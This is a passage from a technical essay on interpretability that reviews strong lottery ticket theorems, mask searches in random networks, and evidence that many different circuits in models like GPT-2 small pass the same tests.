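The host therefore needs two subset sums for each target weight w. The mask must keep some neurons with positive a whose products ab add up to about w, and some with negative a whose products also add up to about w.

Suppose the five numbers above are the products ab of five neurons with positive a. Keeping the neurons with 0.62, −0.41 and 0.15 gives 0.36x for positive x and zero for negative x, so a separate group of neurons with negative a has to produce roughly 0.37x for negative x. A random hidden layer has outgoing weights of both signs, so unlike the toy network it can produce negative outputs. The product of two uniform random numbers is not uniform, because small values are more common, but Pensia and colleagues show that Lueker's result still applies.

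To imitate a target neuron with d incoming weights, the mask divides the host's hidden layer into d blocks and cuts incoming weights until each block receives only one input. Each block then approximates one term $w_ix_i$ to within ε/d, which keeps the total error below ε. Other neurons in the same target layer can share these blocks, because each has its own connections from them and the mask can keep a different subset for each neuron. With this sharing, a layer of d neurons needs a hidden layer of about d log(d/ε) neurons, instead of d times as many.

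The remaining step is to stack the layers and control the error that passes from one to the next. Pensia and colleagues allow each layer an error of ε/2l, relative to the length of its input. The target's layers can't lengthen a vector, and applying ReLU can't increase the distance between two vectors. An error that enters a layer therefore doesn't grow there, and the layer only adds its own. The host's signal can be slightly longer than the target's, which makes the later errors slightly larger, but after l layers the total is at most

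$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{2l}\Bigr)^{l}-1\;<\;e^{\varepsilon/2}-1\;<\;\varepsilon$$

With ten layers and ε = 0.1, for example, the left-hand side is about 0.051.

The resulting host has 2l layers, and its hidden blocks have a total width of

$$C\,d\,\log\frac{d^2l}{\min\{\varepsilon,\delta\}}$$

In the example with d = 100, this is about 1,600 times the constant C, compared with 10¹⁹ before.

Much of this depends on the assumption that the target's layers can't lengthen a vector. Orseau and colleagues show that without it, an error can grow by a factor of up to d at every layer, so the precision required of each weight becomes exponentially finer with depth. The older construction would then need a host network whose size grows exponentially with depth. Theirs would go from 630 neurons per target weight to 2,450, because its size grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

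Pensia and colleagues also prove something stronger about the order of events. Malach and colleagues fix a target and then draw the host. In the later theorem we draw the host once, and with probability at least 1 − δ it contains a suitable mask for every target of the given shape:

$$\forall g\;\exists m\;\forall x:\;\|f_m(x)-g(x)\|<\varepsilon$$

The same random network thus contains one subnetwork that approximates g and another that approximates −g. Each has an error below ε and so proves that a subnetwork approximating its target exists, but each would be a false description of what the intact network does.

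These proofs construct the mask from the target's weights, which a researcher with only examples of the task doesn't have. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient method can find the best weight mask for every distribution of data, because such a method would also solve the general problem of fitting small networks to data, which is known to be hard. Natale and colleagues note that nobody has proved that any efficient method reliably finds strong lottery tickets, although experiments suggest that some do. So although the probability that a large random host contains a suitable subnetwork is close to 1, the likelihood ratio depends on the probability that a search finds one, which has to be estimated by experiment.

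### Convolutions, attention and sparse subnetworks

Natale and colleagues survey extensions of the theorems to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every place in an image, and to equivariant networks, a wider class. In an equivariant network, transforming the input, for instance by rotating an image, transforms the output in a corresponding way. Setting single weights to zero could destroy this symmetry, so in the proof each layer is a weighted combination of symmetric building blocks, and the mask switches those blocks on or off.

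Transformers were missing from this list until Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved a version for attention. To decide how much position i should take from position j, an attention head multiplies the vector at i by a query matrix $W_Q$ and the vector at j by a key matrix $W_K$, and compares the results. The comparison depends only on the product

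$$W_Q W_K^{\top}$$

A mask over one random matrix can't approximate an arbitrary matrix, because each entry has only a single random weight to keep or drop. But each entry in a product of two matrices is a sum of many terms, one for each hidden dimension of the head, so the subset-sum argument applies again and the host needs no extra layers. The same argument applies to the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies and where it writes the result.

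For H heads with inputs of dimension d, a hidden dimension on the order of

$$d\,\log\bigl(H d^{3/2}\bigr)$$

is enough. Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers, provided they have no normalization layers, which rescale the signal between components. In their experiments, the error fell exponentially as they increased the host's hidden dimension, and it didn't blow up on longer inputs.

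This still doesn't cover a randomly initialized GPT-2 small. Its heads have a hidden dimension of 64 for inputs of dimension 768, while the theorem requires a hidden dimension larger than the input dimension. The model also has normalization layers throughout.

Circuits usually keep a small share of a model, but nothing so far limits how much of the host a mask may keep. According to Natale and colleagues, the tickets of Pensia and colleagues contain a constant fraction of the host's weights. Those of Malach and colleagues are about as small as the target, but sit in an enormous host. Natale and colleagues worked out what happens in between. If the mask may keep only a share γ of the weights, the host needs on the order of

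$$\frac{d^2\,\log^2(l\,d^2/\varepsilon)}{H(\gamma)}\quad\text{weights per layer, where}\quad H(\gamma)=-\gamma\log_2\gamma-(1-\gamma)\log_2(1-\gamma)$$

H is the binary entropy, which equals 1 when γ is one half and about 0.08 when γ is 1%. Limiting the mask to 1% of the weights instead of half therefore makes the host about 12 times larger. For linear targets, Natale and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so the larger host isn't just a weakness of their construction.

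The entropy appears here because a network with N weights has roughly $2^{N\cdot H(\gamma)}$ masks that keep a share γ. For GPT-2 small, with 32,491 edges and γ = 3.56%, N·H(γ) is the same 7,200 bits of choice as in the earlier calculation for the IOI circuit. A host needs at least as many bits of choice as it takes to specify the target to within ε. Sparsity lowers the number of bits per weight, but a larger host can make up for it. So to judge whether the existence of a small circuit is surprising, we also need to know the size of the network it came from.

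### What the number of masks rules out

The same counting argument limits what a random network can contain. Its weights carry no information about the target, so all of that information must come from the mask, and a network with N weights has at most $2^N$ masks.

Pensia and colleagues use this to show that their host is about as small as it can be. They consider linear targets, which multiply the input by a d × d matrix that can't lengthen a vector. Among these matrices there are at least $(1/2\varepsilon)^{d^2}$ that lie more than 2ε apart. One subnetwork can be within ε of only one of them. If the host is to have at least an even chance of containing any given target, it must therefore satisfy

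$$2^{N}\ge\tfrac12\Bigl(\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Bigr)^{d^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad N\ge d^2\log_2\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}-1$$

For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, a target with 10,000 weights needs a host with at least 56,000. This lower bound holds for any distribution of the host's weights.

Boolean functions give a simpler example. A Boolean function of seven inputs assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ such functions. A network with 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ masks, so its subnetworks can compute at most one in 2²⁸ (about 270 million) of these functions. Edge masks on GPT-2 small become too few to cover every Boolean function at 15 inputs, where there are 2 to the power of 32,768 functions and only 2 to the power of 32,491 masks.

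A large network therefore does not necessarily contain a subnetwork for every function. But nearly all Boolean functions of 15 inputs are patternless lists of 0s and 1s that nobody would call a task. Researchers look for functions with short descriptions, such as "output the name that occurs only once", and there are far fewer of these. Counting masks does not show whether a network contains subnetworks for most functions with short descriptions.

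### Masks over neurons, heads and edges

The theorems rely on switching off single weights, while most circuits consist of whole heads or edges. Coarser masks can be much weaker. Malach and colleagues studied masks over whole neurons in random two-layer networks and found that choosing which neurons to keep is about as powerful as leaving the first layer random and training only the output weights. Earlier work had shown that such a model can't approximate even one ReLU neuron unless the number of random neurons or the size of the output weights grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Roughly speaking, a neuron mask must keep or remove all of a neuron's incoming weights together, and with many inputs a random set of weights rarely resembles the one needed. A weight mask can remove individual weights from the set.

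The obstacle is smaller when the claim concerns a finite list of examples. Malach and colleagues also prove that, for m examples arbitrarily labelled +1 or −1, a wide enough random two-layer network has a neuron mask that gets every label right. The required width grows polynomially with m and doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it is larger if the random neurons can barely distinguish some of the examples. So even with coarse masks, existence claims are easy to confirm on a fixed list of prompts. The theorem doesn't cover examples outside the list.

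GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so it isn't wide in this sense if the mask covers heads. Choosing 26 of them, the number in the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues, takes about 95 bits. Masks of this size can match only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰ possible answer patterns on 200 two-way prompts. A search over them is therefore much less able to fit arbitrary answers than a search over edge masks with 7,200 bits of choice. This is a reason to give head-level circuits more credit than edge-level ones, although the counting argument doesn't show how many head masks would pass the IOI test.

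Edge masks can't assemble arbitrary vectors in the way that weight masks assemble arbitrary weights. The input to a component is the sum of the vectors that arrive along the kept edges, which resembles a subset sum, but each vector in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and a mask keeps or cuts all of them together. No component receives more than 157 edges at any of its inputs, so on a given prompt a mask can produce at most 2¹⁵⁷ different sums there. Coming within 0.5 of every vector of length up to 1 would take at least 2⁷⁶⁸ sums. The IOI task requires much less, since a mask only has to raise one name's score above another's. Natale and colleagues cite a proof for masks over larger structures in convolutional networks, which uses subset sums of vectors and a host polynomially larger than the target. Nothing comparable seems to exist for the edges of a transformer.

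The theorems also use zero ablation, so a weight that is off contributes nothing. Under resample or mean ablation, a cut edge still adds a vector to the sum, one that the mask didn't select and can't remove.

The proofs assume that weights are independent random draws, which trained weights are not. Training could make suitable masks rarer, because correlated weights give less varied sums. It could also make them much more common, because a trained language model already has heads that copy names or detect repetition, and a mask can combine these into a computation that the intact model doesn't perform. In a random network, the mask has to form every such part from individual weights. I think the second effect is likely to be larger for tasks close to what the model learned, but none of the theorems is evidence either way.

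## Searching for masks in untrained networks

The theorems show that large random networks contain suitable masks, but not that a search will find them. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether searches succeed, at first by training masks for image classification.

### Supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, studied the original lottery ticket experiment, whose mask keeps the weights that end up large after training. They applied the mask to the network's initial weights and tested it without retraining. It classified nearly 40% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly. Without a mask or with a random one, the same network scored about 10%, which is chance. They called masks that beat chance in this way supermasks.

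A stricter rule, which ranked large weights highest if they had kept their sign during training, reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Replacing each initial weight with a constant of the same sign raised these scores to 86% and 41%.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by arguing that "masking is training". Training moves many weights towards zero, and a mask that sets those weights to zero moves them in the same direction. In one test of this idea, they retrained masked networks with some of the removed weights frozen at their initial values instead of at zero. The networks did at least as well as with all the removed weights at zero when only those that had moved away from zero during training kept their initial values, but they generally did worse when all the removed weights did.

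Zhou and colleagues then trained masks directly. They gave each weight an adjustable number, which a sigmoid function turned into a probability of keeping that weight. On every pass through the network, they drew a new random mask from these probabilities. Gradient descent adjusted the numbers while the weights stayed frozen. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST and 65.4% on CIFAR-10. With constant-size weights, scaled up to compensate for the removed ones, the best masks scored 98.0% on MNIST, compared with 97.7% for ordinary training. On the deepest CIFAR-10 network, they scored 76.5%, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training.

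### Edge-popup

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, suspected that the random draws limited this method, because a large network would almost never use the same mask twice. Their algorithm, edge-popup, removes the randomness. It gives every weight a score, keeps the k% of weights with the highest scores in each layer, and sets the rest to zero. It then runs a batch of examples through the network, uses the loss to update the scores, and selects the top k% again.

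The difficulty is in changing the scores. A small change in a score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup therefore ignores the ranking step when it computes gradients, a trick known as the straight-through estimator. For a weight $w_{uv}$ from neuron u to neuron v, the update is

$$s_{uv}\leftarrow s_{uv}-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial I_v}\,w_{uv}Z_u$$

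where $Z_u$ is u's output, $I_v$ is v's total input and α is the step size. The score rises if the weight's contribution $w_{uv}Z_u$ would push v's input in the direction that lowers the loss. This also applies to weights that are currently off, so they can return.

Suppose a neuron has three incoming weights that would contribute 0.6, −1.0 and 0.4, with scores of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.35, and the mask keeps the two with the highest scores. The neuron's input is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. Suppose also that the gradient is −1, so a higher input would lower the loss. With α = 0.1, the scores become 0.56, 0.30 and 0.39. The third weight replaces the second, and the input rises to 1.0. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that such a swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the mask stays the same.

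The algorithm was also used on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, to search a large image network called Wide ResNet-50 with random weights of constant magnitude. It found a mask that kept 30% of the weights, or 20.6 million, and reached 73.3% accuracy. A fully trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, had the same accuracy. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

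On CIFAR-10, the best masks kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that the number of possible masks is largest near 50%. When they widened the network but kept the subnetwork the same size, accuracy rose, so the subnetworks improved when the search had more weights to choose from.

### Later searches

A search doesn't need gradients. In *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms*, Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) start with 100 random masks, test the accuracy of each, combine good ones, flip occasional entries and keep the best 100 for the next round. Their largest network reached nearly 100% accuracy on points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. On two concentric rings, which overlap slightly, it reached 91.6%, close to the accuracy of ordinary training. With ten classes of handwritten digits, average accuracy fell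 to about 54%.

Edge-popup did worse than the genetic algorithm on the moons and the rings. On the rings, it never beat chance with the two weight distributions that Ramanujan and colleagues had recommended, but it did with uniform weights. Altmann and colleagues don't determine the cause. I suspect the networks that failed had no biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, because the paper mentions random biases only for the uniform runs. A ReLU network without biases doubles its outputs when its input doubles, so it gives the same answer at every distance from the centre in a given direction, and no mask could make it tell the rings apart. If I'm right about the biases, the failure came from the host network rather than the search.

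A search can also fail because of its settings. In *Double-Scoring*, Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) searched a small random network for masks that classify FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes. With 10% of the weights kept, random masks classified 8.9% of the images correctly, compared with 77.7% for masks found by edge-popup. But when they varied the share of weights kept in each layer, edge-popup's accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 84.4%.

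Their own method adds dummy scores that belong to no weight and ranks them together with the real ones, so the number of real weights kept depends on how many outrank the dummies. This removes the need to choose what share of weights to keep in each layer. The method scored 82.7%, but it kept 18.7% of the weights. In a run that ended with 10% kept, it scored 78.0%, hardly better than edge-popup, and its clearest gain is in reliability.

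Masks also work in random transformers. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, used one layer of random weights and applied a different mask to it for each layer of the transformer. The masked networks scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation benchmarks in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained word embeddings, which contain learned information, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of the trained transformers' scores. Otsuka and colleagues have since used their proof for attention to derive a new way of drawing the random weights, which produced better subnetworks in their experiments.

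So for many tasks, a search in an untrained network has a good chance of success. This doesn't directly apply to circuits, which usually keep a few percent of a model's edges, whereas the masks here select single weights and mostly keep a larger share of them. When Christopherson and colleagues let edge-popup keep only 5% of the weights, its accuracy dropped to 60.6%.

### Does the function come from the mask or the weights?

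The counting argument relied on the fact that everything task-specific in an untrained network comes from the mask, and the experiments support this. Networks with random masks perform at chance. Two methods that choose the weights in advance by a simple measure of importance also did no better than chance on FashionMNIST. The masks that work were all learned from examples in some way, whether by gradient descent, by selection or by copying from a trained network.

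*Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) uses one fixed random network to learn thousands of tasks, with a different mask for each. *No Free Prune* (2024) argues that a mask found through training should count towards a network's effective number of parameters, even though it only removes weights.

A mask can hold a lot of information. The FashionMNIST network has about 334,000 weights, so specifying which 10% are chosen takes about 157,000 bits. The search used 5,000 training images, whose labels amount to about 16,600 bits, so the mask could in principle store all of the labels nine times over. The masked network also classified most of the test images correctly, so the mask must encode something more general than the training labels, but ordinary training also achieves this by adjusting weights.

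The weights still matter. Ramanujan and colleagues note that each mask is specific to the random weights it was trained on, and their ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.95% when they drew the weights from a normal distribution instead of giving them all the same magnitude. The function depends on both the mask and the weights, but the same network would have served equally well for other tasks with different masks.

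In a trained network, the weights contain learned information too, and a mask trained on the task may add more. We can't tell from the subnetwork's accuracy how much the weights and the mask each contributed.

### Random transformers without masks

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the random inner layers of small transformers without masking any part of the network. They trained only the embeddings, which turn input symbols into vectors, and the unembedding, which turns the final vectors into predictions. Two-layer models of width 1,024 scored 100% on all four algorithmic tasks: addition modulo 199, addition of ten-digit numbers, recalling a value seen earlier in the input, and checking whether parentheses balance.

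Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random layers can already perform these tasks, given a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs. But the encoding is learned, which again raises the question of whether the computation was already in the random network or came from training. For modular addition, training adjusts roughly 400,000 numbers, many more than the 39,601 possible sums, and the embeddings end up arranged in circles, as they do in fully trained models. Much of the method may therefore be in the embeddings.

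Parenthesis balancing is better evidence that the random layers contribute. The task has only four symbols, and the models still scored 100% when the positional embeddings were also frozen, which left about 8,000 trained parameters. But when the task was to memorize a random table, a random transformer of width 128 learned only 4.53% of the entries, compared with 80.54% for a fully trained one, and stored 0.41 bits per trained parameter instead of 2.88. Random layers seem to help only when they are wide and the task has a regular structure. At width 16, a random transformer scored 1.3% on modular addition, while a fully trained one scored 97.2%.

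Zhong and Andreas found that these models compute in a small subspace of their internal vectors, not in a sparse subnetwork. The intact network performs the task, which matters for the use claim because an account of how the network does so could be true of it. With a supermask, the unmasked network gives random answers, so an account of a mechanism can only be true of the part that remains after masking.

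Random layers can't always replace pretrained ones. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares a frozen six-layer random transformer with a frozen slice of the same width from Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's language models. The random transformer did worse on copying and addition. On a third task, its loss stayed at 0.693, the value for guessing between two options, through 50,000 training steps, while the pretrained slice learned the task.

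### Comparing pretrained and random encoders

The same kind of comparison can make a mask search informative. To find out what the language encoder BERT had learned in pretraining, Cao and colleagues searched it for subnetworks that label parts of speech, parse sentences (work out which word depends on which) and recognize names. They then repeated the search after resetting the encoder's layers to random values, and again after resetting the word embeddings as well.

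For comparison, they also trained an ordinary probe, a small neural network that reads the frozen encoder's output. Such a probe may learn the task by itself, in which case its success says little about the encoder. Both methods also train a final classification layer. All scores are out of 100:

| Task | Method | Pretrained | Layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
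| Parts of speech | Ordinary probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Parsing | Ordinary probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | Ordinary probe | 84.80 | 69.35 | 53.25 |

Suppose we count a search as successful if the subnetwork scores at least 80. For parsing, the search succeeds in the pretrained encoder and fails in both random ones, so success is good evidence that pretraining put something useful for parsing into the weights. For parts of speech, the search succeeds even when the layers are random, because the pretrained word embeddings alone provide much of the information needed to identify a word's type. Success on that task is therefore almost no evidence about the encoder's layers. The random encoder provides an estimate of how often the search would succeed without the learned weights, which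 is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

The gap between scores on the pretrained and reset encoders is wider for subnetworks than for the ordinary probe on all three tasks. Resetting the layers lowers the parsing score by 32.6 points for subnetworks and by 22.6 for the probe. Cao and colleagues attribute this difference partly to subnetworks being worse at learning tasks on their own. The table supports that explanation mainly for names with everything reset. With only the layers reset, the two methods score about the same on parsing, and the wider gap there comes from the subnetwork's higher score on the pretrained encoder.

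The results also depend on how fine the mask is. The masks in the table switch whole neurons on or off, which allows about 55,000 yes-or-no choices across BERT's 72 weight matrices. Masks over single weights would allow about 42 million, and might do much better on the random encoder. Cao and colleagues also tried masks that keep or remove entire matrices, which allow only 72 choices, and accuracy on parsing and parts of speech remained high. A parser can't fit in 72 bits, so apart from what the classification layer learned, the ability must have come from the pretrained weights.

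I think comparing BERT with a random encoder is the best reply to the suspicion that a mask search only finds what it has trained into the mask, but it doesn't establish that BERT uses the subnetwork the search finds. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and its pretraining never required it to output a parse. The comparison shows that its weights contain parts from which a mask and a classifier can build a parser. A random encoder lacks those parts, so searching one doesn't show how often a search would succeed in a trained network that has them but doesn't combine them as the mask does.

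## How many subnetworks pass the same test in a trained network

A trained network may contain many subnetworks that pass the same test. A search returns one of them, but we can't tell from a successful search which one, if any, describes the intact network. Researchers have counted these subnetworks in very small networks by testing every circuit. In language models, they repeat the search and compare the results.

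### Counting every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on logic gates. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, which gives 18 weights and 262,144 possible masks (choices of which weights to keep). They ran every circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning ones that gave the right answer on all the test data.

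They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. For each interpretation, they chose a cut-off for each neuron, treated activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, and identified the gate that the neuron then computed. The gates had to be consistent with one another and with the network's activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations of one tiny network.

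Many of these explanations differ less than you might expect from their number. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. One of the circuit's neurons becomes less active as more inputs are 1. If activity above 0.321 counts as 1, the neuron is a NOR gate, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 0. If the cut-off is −0.003 instead, it is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. Both interpretations fit the same description of the neuron's activity. The 85 circuits do keep different weights, but some may differ only in weights that don't affect the answers.

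As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. The number of weight masks grew even faster, from 2¹⁰ to 2⁴⁰, so the share of masks that work very likely fell. But a search doesn't pick masks at random, so having more working masks can make one easier to find even if they are a smaller share of the total.

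Training the same network on several gates lowered the count, presumably because the tasks had to share neurons. The decrease was statistically significant only up to four gates. A language model learns far more tasks but is also far larger, and we can't tell from this experiment which difference would affect the count more.

Networks trained on noisy inputs had 28.6 perfect circuits on average, compared with 52.3 without noise, but each circuit had about seven times as many interpretations. Networks that had seen some inputs much more often than others tended to have more perfect circuits. Training to a much lower error didn't reduce the number of circuits, so imperfect training doesn't seem to be why there are so many.

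Méloux and colleagues also report that even untrained networks can have several explanations when their random weights happen to compute a logic gate, though they give no counts. These networks perform the task without a mask, like Zhong and Andreas's random transformers and unlike the random networks that contain supermasks.

In a larger test, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which are only three neurons wide. Combining any of these with the intact earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full classifier. But that circuit includes all of the roughly 117,000 weights in those earlier layers, so the result doesn't tell us how many small circuits the classifier has.

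### Repeated searches in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues asked how different two circuits for the same task can be. They used DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues that trains a mask under zero ablation and also requires the rest of the network to fail. They call the result a sheaf, meaning a circuit that contributes to the model's behaviour and can also perform the task in isolation. After each search, they added a penalty to the loss for the next one:

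$$\lambda_o\,\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

R is the set of edges that earlier circuits use, |E| is the number of edges in the whole network, and $l_e$ is the adjustable number that determines whether edge e stays on. Training keeps an edge in R only if its contribution to the task outweighs the penalty.

On the IOI task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, and with either circuit removed, the rest of the network scored about 46%. The circuits shared 96 of the 2,351 distinct edges they contained between them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges, although Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. On grammar tasks and a task about Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit scored above 91%.

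The penalty accounts for much of the difference between the circuits. Without it, two searches started from different random seeds found circuits that overlapped by 18.5% on IOI and by 20% to 26% on the other tasks. Even with the penalty, the first two circuits in a longer series of IOI searches overlapped by 12.9%, so 4.1% appears unusually low.

The longer series had 20 searches. Chen and colleagues also repeated two other methods, Edge Pruning with new random seeds and ACDC with a different order of attention heads within each layer:

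| Method on IOI | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.59% |
| Edge Pruning, task loss | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.65% |
| Edge Pruning, KL divergence | 499 | 226 | 787 | 96.95% |
| ACDC, resample ablation | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
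| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

Chen and colleagues take the small number of edges shared by all 20 circuits as evidence that the searches don't converge on a common core. This measure is strict, though, because an edge is excluded if a single search misses it. An edge that each search independently finds with a probability of 90% has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 circuits.

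The other columns suggest more agreement. If 20 sets of 929 edges were chosen at random, almost certainly no edge would appear in all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges. The 20 circuits found with the penalty covered only 7,382, or 23% of the network. So many subnetworks pass the test, but the searches kept finding them in the same part of the model, even when the loss penalized this.

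In Pythia-160M, a language model of similar size, the penalty again reduced the number of edges shared by all 20 circuits. These circuits are weaker evidence because they had more than twice as many edges and got only about 80% of the IOI prompts right.

The two rows for Edge Pruning differ only in what the masked model has to reproduce. The task loss requires it to pick the correct name from two, while KL divergence requires it to match the original model's probabilities for all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% under the task loss and by 34% under KL divergence. This fits the earlier counting argument, because each prompt constrains the mask far more under KL divergence, so fewer masks can pass.

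Chen and colleagues think the higher agreement comes from edges that preserve the model's other predictions and have little to do with the task, which would make the stability misleading. They may be right, but the use claim is about the intact model, so requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour seems a reasonable way to rule out false accounts. To decide between these views, we would need to know whether the extra shared edges affect the choice of name.

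### Variation from the prompts

EAP makes no random choices, but its circuits also vary. When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the IOI prompts, EAP selected different edges. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* studies similar instability in EAP-IG, treating a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample of data. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, that study found that gradient-based scores vary widely across inputs.

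Because the method ranks edges by their average scores, a little noise can change which ones it keeps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two edges have true average scores of 0.10 and 0.09, and that each score varies independently from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.10. A sample of 100 prompts has a 24% chance of ranking them in the wrong order. If that happens and the cut-off falls between them, the method keeps the weaker edge and drops the stronger one.

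This variation doesn't by itself show that many subnetworks pass the test, because some of the selected circuits may not work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared EAP-IG with ACDC on a copying task at the same circuit size. In models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. The DiscoGP results don't have this problem, because all of those IOI circuits scored at least 98.8%.

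### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues also ran the 11 edges common to all 20 circuits as a separate circuit, which selected the right name more than 90% of the time. An exhaustive search within this circuit found three edges that together score 86.7% without the other eight. These three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to attention head 10.7, and then to the output.

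The second edge reaches only the head's value input, so the head has something to copy, but its query and key inputs receive nothing. It therefore can't favour any position and should average over the sentence so far. Wang and colleagues classify head 10.7 as a negative name mover, meaning that it lowers the score of the names it attends to. If it averages over the sentence, it lowers the repeated name's score about twice as much as the other name's, which leaves the correct name with the higher score.

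This is probably how the three edges perform the task, although Chen and colleagues don't analyse it. According to Wang and colleagues, the same head in the intact model attends mostly to the right name and so makes the right answer less likely. The three-edge circuit would then be a witness whose main component does the opposite of what it does in the intact model.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, because cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more. In the three-edge circuit itself, however, cutting any edge disconnects the output from the input. Cutting any two edges in the full model lowered accuracy to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

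The results for pairs of edges are puzzling. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the head can affect the answer only through the last few components. Yet also removing the edge from the first MLP layer to the head lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. The paper doesn't explain why.

Other results suggest that the three edges matter a great deal for IOI circuits. Removing them from the circuits found earlier lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and when Chen and colleagues banned all three from the search, no circuit it found scored above 80%. The search succeeded without them only when they split the prompts by whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence.

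They conclude that the three edges seem essential only if we treat IOI as a single task. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the right name is always the second one, a subnetwork can output the second name without detecting which name is repeated. Finding a separate mask that works for each group is also a weaker result than finding one mask that works for both. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether any circuit can do the whole IOI task well without these edges.

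### A theorem about colliding circuits

Chen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why different circuits can give the same answers. Like the strong lottery ticket proofs, it uses sums over subsets. It leaves out normalization layers and assumes that each kept edge adds a nearly fixed amount to the model's final scores, whichever other edges are kept. Two circuits then give nearly the same scores if the amounts their edges add have nearly the same total.

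Suppose each circuit has s of the network's E edges, and there are D scores to match across all the prompts. If no edge changes a score by more than B, we can divide the possible totals into about $(2sB/\delta+1)^D$ cells in which scores differ by at most δ. When

$$\binom{E}{s}>\Bigl(\frac{2sB}{\delta}+1\Bigr)^{D}$$

there are more circuits than cells, so at least two circuits must share a cell. A stricter version of the condition guarantees that one such pair has a low overlap.

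The argument shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and both could be wrong. The theorem concludes that they are faithful by also assuming that any circuit's scores differ from the full model's by less than half the gap between the model's top two scores. A circuit that meets this condition always gives the model's answer, so the theorem assumes most of what it concludes.

The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof masks only the outputs of whole heads and MLP layers, of which GPT-2 small has 156. If we generously count all 32,491 edges instead, take circuits of 1,158 edges and set B equal to δ, some pair must collide when there are at most about 640 scores to match. But a pair overlapping by 4.1% or less is guaranteed only for about three scores, and the IOI searches involved far more prompts than that. Such pairs can exist even when the condition fails, but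 the theorem doesn't explain why the searches found one.

### Stability above the level of edges

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also finds circuits with different edges but interprets them differently. Its main task is copying. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, then has to produce the target. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from each of four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. Three searches for each combination of model and word source gave 75 circuits.

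In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5% on average, while circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6%. So repeating the search changed the circuit almost as much as changing the band did. Only 1% to 2% of the edges that appeared for just one band turned up in all three searches for that band.

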